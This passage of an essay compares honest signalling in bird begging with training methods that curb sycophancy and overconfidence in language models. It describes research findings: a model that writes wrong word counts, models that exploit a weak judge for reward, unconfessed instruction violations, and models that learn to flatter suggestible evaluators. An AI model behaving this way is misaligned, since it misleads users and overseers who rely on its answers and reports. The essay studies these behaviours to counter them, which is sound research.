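The engine has to commit to the lower weight. Once owners have adjusted to 0.59, their signals are more reliable and would justify a weight of 0.74, so there is always a reason to raise it. Competition can make commitment impossible. A bank that underweighted credit scores would lose out to banks that used them fully, even if every bank would lend more accurately when all of them underweighted the scores.

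The argument depends on people differing in how much they game. If every owner inflated the signal by the same amount, the engine could subtract it. The best weight falls as gaming gets stronger, but when quality and gaming ability are unrelated, it never falls below about 79% of the weight where updating settles. The result can reverse if the receiver values gaming ability itself, as a college might if students who are good at preparing for tests also do better in their courses.

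Chicks meet the main condition, because equally hungry chicks with different experience beg differently. Commitment is less certain. If chicks inherited a fixed way of begging, selection would favour parents that gave begging the weight it deserved, which leads to the equivalent of 0.68. But house sparrow chicks adjust their begging within hours to what brings them food. A parent that underreacted might therefore get more reliable begging from its own brood, so selection could favour underreacting.

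A developer can commit more easily, by fixing the reward before training starts. Refitting the reward model to each new policy's answers is more like the engine's repeated updating. The developer also has to reduce the weight of approval relative to other terms in the objective, since multiplying the whole objective by 0.6 leaves the best policy unchanged. In the earlier example of a bonus for sounding confident, a smaller bonus made the model's tone a better guide to accuracy.

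It is harder to say how far a developer should go, because finding the best weight would require measuring differences in gaming ability. A single policy writes all the answers, so those differences have to come from the questions, some of which leave more room for flattery or padding than others.

### Ignoring begging altogether

In the search engine example, a weight of zero makes every signal honest, but the engine learns nothing from signals it doesn't use. Grodzinski and Lotem tested the equivalent in 2007 by hand-raising house sparrow chicks under two feeding rules. The rule that responded to begging did better than the one that did not.

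One possible reason is that begging helps parents feed chicks at regular intervals. Grodzinski, Hauber and Lotem (2009), in *The role of feeding regularity and nestling digestive efficiency in parent-offspring communication*, tested this by varying whether visits, feedings or both were regular or extremely irregular. Regularity made no difference to how the chicks grew, how efficiently they digested food or how hard they begged.

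They did find a different possible benefit. Among chicks fed at regular intervals, those that begged less and needed more persuasion to accept food also digested it less efficiently. Feeding a nearly full chick may therefore waste some of the food. If so, much of the value of begging may be that parents can stop feeding a chick when it stops begging. This was a correlation, and it did not appear among chicks fed at irregular intervals.

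A developer can ignore approval where outcome checks provide a better reward, but doing so elsewhere would discard useful evidence. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, for example, approval training produced better summaries than imitation alone.

### Rewarding modest signals early

Parents may be able to keep begging quiet by feeding chicks before they get very hungry, because the sparrows in the training experiment learned restraint only when they were fed whatever their posture.

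A developer can first train a policy to imitate cautious answers, but for the caution to last, the rewards that follow must favour it, or at least not penalise it. If raters score a hesitant right answer below a confident one, further training will remove the hesitation. Scoring the two equally removes the advantage of sounding confident on right answers, though confidence may still raise the scores of wrong ones.

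### Penalties in coot families

American coots, which are common marsh birds, punish some of their young. The biologist Bruce Lyon describes this behavior in *Coot Soap Opera, Part III* (2017). For about the first ten days after hatching, parents mostly feed whichever chick reaches them first. Larger chicks swim faster, and many of the smaller ones starve. Parents then start to "tousle" chicks, grabbing them by the back of the neck and shaking them. The chicks scream but are not seriously hurt, and they keep away from the parent for a while afterwards.

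Parents tousle large chicks more than small ones, and often punish a large chick that snatches food meant for a smaller one. Each parent also picks a favourite from the youngest survivors and feeds it much more than the rest. Some favourites end up larger than their older siblings. Discover magazine describes tousling as a way to discourage the bigger chicks from begging for so much food.

A penalty like this can make begging more honest if it falls mainly on chicks that need food less. Suppose begging itself doesn't lower a chick's payoff, but each tousling lowers it by 0.5. A parent tousles healthy chicks half the time they beg and needy ones a tenth of the time. With the gains from the Sidney game, a healthy chick loses 0.05 on average by begging, while a needy one gains 0.65. The parent itself imposes this condition-dependent trade-off.

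But the parent has to identify the healthy chicks by something other than their begging. Coots seem to use size, age and behaviour such as snatching food. Lyon and Shizuka (2020), in *Extreme offspring ornamentation in American coots is favored by selection within families*, found that redder chicks were more likely to become favourites. Chicks from later eggs are redder, and a chick can't choose when its egg is laid, so colour may be a reliable guide to age. In broods experimentally matched for age, redness had no detectable effect on which chicks became favourites.

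These observations do not show that coots punish exaggeration itself. A large chick that is truly hungry may still get tousled for coming too close. Favourites can also get their rivals punished by climbing on the parent's back and neck while twittering rapidly. The irritated parent often attacks a sibling nearby. Lyon reports that other chicks learn to move away as soon as the twittering starts.

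Penalties in training have the same basic requirement. A developer can deduct points for flattery or unsupported certainty only if an evaluator can recognise them. If the evaluator mistakes a blunt correction for rudeness, the penalty will discourage corrections. To separate right answers from wrong ones, the penalty must also fall more heavily on wrong answers, which requires some evidence of which answers are wrong.

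### Keeping count of calls

A parent may know how often its chick calls even if it never finds out whether a particular call was honest. Rich and Zollman (2015), in *Honesty through repeated interactions*, added this knowledge to the Sidney game. In their version, the parent feeds a calling chick only if the chick's overall rate of calling stays at or below a limit.

Suppose that a chick is needy on 10 visits out of 100, and the parent will stop feeding it if it calls more than 10 times. If the chick calls when it is healthy, it gains 0.2 but uses up a call that would have gained it 0.7 when needy. It does best to call only when it is needy, even if calling itself does it almost no harm. The threat to stop feeding keeps the chick's calls honest and within the limit, so the parent never has to carry it out.

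If the limit is too high, the chick will use the spare calls when it is healthy. With the same numbers, once a chick calls on more than half of visits, the parent would do better to ignore its calls. If the limit is too low, the chick will sometimes stay silent when it is needy. Many limits can be stable, so the model does not guarantee full honesty.

The rule also requires the parent to recognise each chick and to know roughly how often it should be needy. Rich and Zollman's model takes that frequency as given. An honest chick that is in poor condition, or facing a cold week, would call more often than the limit allows, and the parent would treat it as a cheat.

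Some evidence suggests that animals track how often others signal. Several experiments found that rodents and primates respond differently to alarm calls depending on the caller's record, though meerkats seem not to. Evidence from begging is limited because most experiments keep begging within the normal range, so they don't test how a parent responds to far too many calls. Rich and Zollman mention the common cuckoo as a difficulty for their theory, since reed warblers respond to its very rapid calling with more food.

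A developer could set a similar limit on how often a policy sounds certain. Standard RLHF scores each answer on its own, but a training program can easily count the certain-sounding answers in a batch. The limit would stop the policy from sounding certain about everything, but it wouldn't by itself make certainty a sign of accuracy. A chick saves its calls for when it is needy because food is worth more to it then, but a policy that earns the same approval for right and wrong answers has no such reason to save its certainty for the right ones.

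By limiting how far the policy moves from the original model, the RLHF penalty could make the policy tend to sound certain mostly where the original model would have. This would preserve whatever the original model's tone revealed about its accuracy, but wouldn't make the tone more informative.

### Scoring stated confidence

Scoring rules penalize misplaced confidence more directly. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" earns 0. If a policy has a probability *t* of being right, answering earns it an average of *t* − 3(1 − *t*) points, which is positive only if *t* is above 75%. Without the deduction, the policy would score best by guessing every time. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) notes that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty.

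A finer rule asks for a probability. The Brier score deducts the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *t* of being right and the policy states *p*, the expected deduction is

*t*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *t*)*p*² = *t*(1 − *t*) + (*p* − *t*)².

The policy can't change the first term on the right by stating a different probability. The second term is zero when *p* equals *t* and grows as *p* moves away from *t* in either direction, so honesty is the best strategy. The result has the same shape as the chick's total fitness under the additive trade-off function.

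The rule also rewards a policy for telling its good answers from its bad ones, though it cannot supply the information needed to do so. A policy that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% has an average deduction of 0.21. If it can recognise that half of its answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half a 50% chance, stating those figures reduces the average deduction to 0.17.

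Approval can undo some of this. If raters add a bonus of 0.2*p* because they like confident answers, the policy scores highest by stating *t* + 0.1. A reader who knew this could subtract 10 points, except at the top of the scale. There, the policy would state 100% confidence for every answer with at least a 90% chance of being right, so the reader couldn't use stated confidence to tell those answers apart.

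The rule also requires some way to check whether each answer was right. If a rater's verdict is used in place of the truth, the rule trains the policy to predict the verdict. Parents have the same difficulty, since they can rarely tell how hungry a chick was when it begged. A chick that begs and then won't swallow shows that it wasn't hungry, but this reveals only the most extreme exaggeration.

### A separate reward for confessions

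In ordinary training, admitting a mistake can lower the reward for an answer. OpenAI tested a way to avoid this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model had answered, the researchers asked it for a second output, called a confession, in which it listed the instructions the answer should have followed, judged whether the answer had followed each one, and noted any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored the confession for honesty alone, and that score had no effect on the reward for the answer.

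In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, though the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had failed to meet the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure seems to count all responses, including those that followed the instructions. If the model misbehaved in 40% of responses, for instance, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to confusion, as when instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake.

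The researchers also trained the model using a weak judge that it could fool to reward both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge with answers that scored higher but were less accurate. Yet its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than an invented one that convinces a judge.

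That assumption may not hold for every task or model, and the experiments used relatively little data and computation. Confessions also do not correct the original misbehaviour, and they are of little use against errors the model does not recognise. For example, a model might not report a sycophantic answer if it thought the user had asked for agreement.

Developers could also destroy the method's main advantage by using confessions to decide which answers to punish, because models would again be penalised for admitting violations. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that using confessions to train away bad behaviour would favour models that either behave well and confess honestly or behave badly and hide it. The researchers used different sets of examples to train answers and confessions.

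A parent bird can't separate the rewards in this way. It wants to know how hungry a chick is to decide whether to feed it, and once begging affects feeding, a full chick has a reason to exaggerate. Developers can use a model's confessions to find problems and warn users without letting those confessions affect the reward for its answers, but they then give up one obvious way of correcting those problems.

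### Labelling the evaluator

A developer may know that some feedback is unreliable but be unable to correct it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) proposed describing the evaluator's weaknesses to the model during training. After training, the developer describes a better evaluator and hopes that the model will behave accordingly.

In a test of sycophancy, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, checked users' answers to one-digit addition problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The prompt included a "suggestibility level", which set the model's reward for endorsing a wrong answer. Correcting it always earned 1 point.

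| Suggestibility label | Reward for endorsing a wrong answer | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | No |
| 33% | 0.5 | Yes |
| 67% | 1 | Yes |
| 100% | 1.5 | Yes |

The researchers trained the model with labels between 33% and 100%, then tested it with the label at 0%. They compared it with a model trained without labels and one trained with shuffled labels that did not match the rewards. They ran each version with nine random seeds.

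| Model | Endorsed a wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The percentages in the middle column seem to be shares of all problems, since they and the accuracy figures add up to nearly 100%. If so, the original model endorsed almost every wrong answer. Training with correct labels more than halved that rate on average. The model learned to follow the label in six of the nine runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three. If those three endorsed wrong answers about as often as the original model, the six successful runs averaged around 9%.

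The test was less demanding than it might appear, because about half of the training examples already rewarded honesty. The researchers drew labels evenly from the training range, and for every label below 67%, the model earned more by correcting a wrong answer than by endorsing it. The model had to extend this behaviour to a stricter label, but it did not have to infer honesty from feedback that always favoured sycophancy.

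In their other experiment, which had no such examples, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate political answers labeled as progressive or conservative, then asked for answers under an "unbiased" label. The model treated opposing sides even-handedly on 64.8% of question pairs, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0% with the same unbiased instruction, though it refused to answer more often. The labels therefore recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost in the biased training. The automated judge that graded the results was from the same family as the model that wrote the training answers, which may have affected the scores.

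The researchers raise two objections to their own method. First, a developer may describe the evaluator wrongly, and the model could then learn from the mistakes in the description. They reply that describing how feedback works should be easier than giving perfect feedback. Second, the model might disregard a description of an evaluator that seems too good to be real. They expect the model to take such descriptions at least somewhat seriously, but are uncertain.

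The method also teaches a model to please evaluators it believes to be suggestible. In the arithmetic test, the model trained with correct labels endorsed more wrong answers as the stated suggestibility rose. Williams and colleagues found that models could learn a similar distinction on their own and target susceptible users. A label of 0% might not stop a model from trying to please a user if everything else in the conversation suggests that the user wants agreement. Neither experiment tested such a conflict.

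Birds have no equivalent of this method, because a parent cannot describe a stricter parent to its chicks.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What it needs in the nest | Whether training supplies it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing some signals | Inattention that the parent can't switch off, and chicks that gain less from food when healthy | Inattention is easy to add, but approval is worth the same for right and wrong answers | Does not separate right answers from wrong ones |
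| Underreaction | A parent that keeps to a weak response, and chicks that adjust to it | Yes, if the developer fixes the weight of approval in advance | The best weight is hard to find, and refitting tends to undo it |
| Ignoring signals | Another way to judge need | Only where an outcome check is available | Discards useful information |
| Early reward for modest signals | Prompt feeding, so that chicks try begging quietly | Yes, through examples of cautious answers | Later rewards for boldness can undo it |
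| Penalties | A way to identify chicks that need food less | Only where an evaluator can detect the fault | Can punish honest signals, or be turned against rivals |
| Keeping count | Recognition of each chick, and knowledge of how often it should be needy | Counting is easy, but the policy has no reason to save certainty for right answers | Limits exaggeration without making each signal accurate |
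| Scoring rules | Later evidence of how hungry the chick was | Where something can establish whether the answer was right | A bonus for confidence distorts the stated probabilities |
| Separate reward for confessions | A report of hunger that does not affect feeding, which would be little use to a parent | Yes, if the developer keeps the two rewards apart | Misses errors that the model does not recognise |
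| Evaluator labels | A way to tell chicks about a stricter parent, which birds lack | Yes, if the developer can describe the evaluator's weaknesses | Failed in three of nine runs, and teaches the model to please suggestible evaluators |
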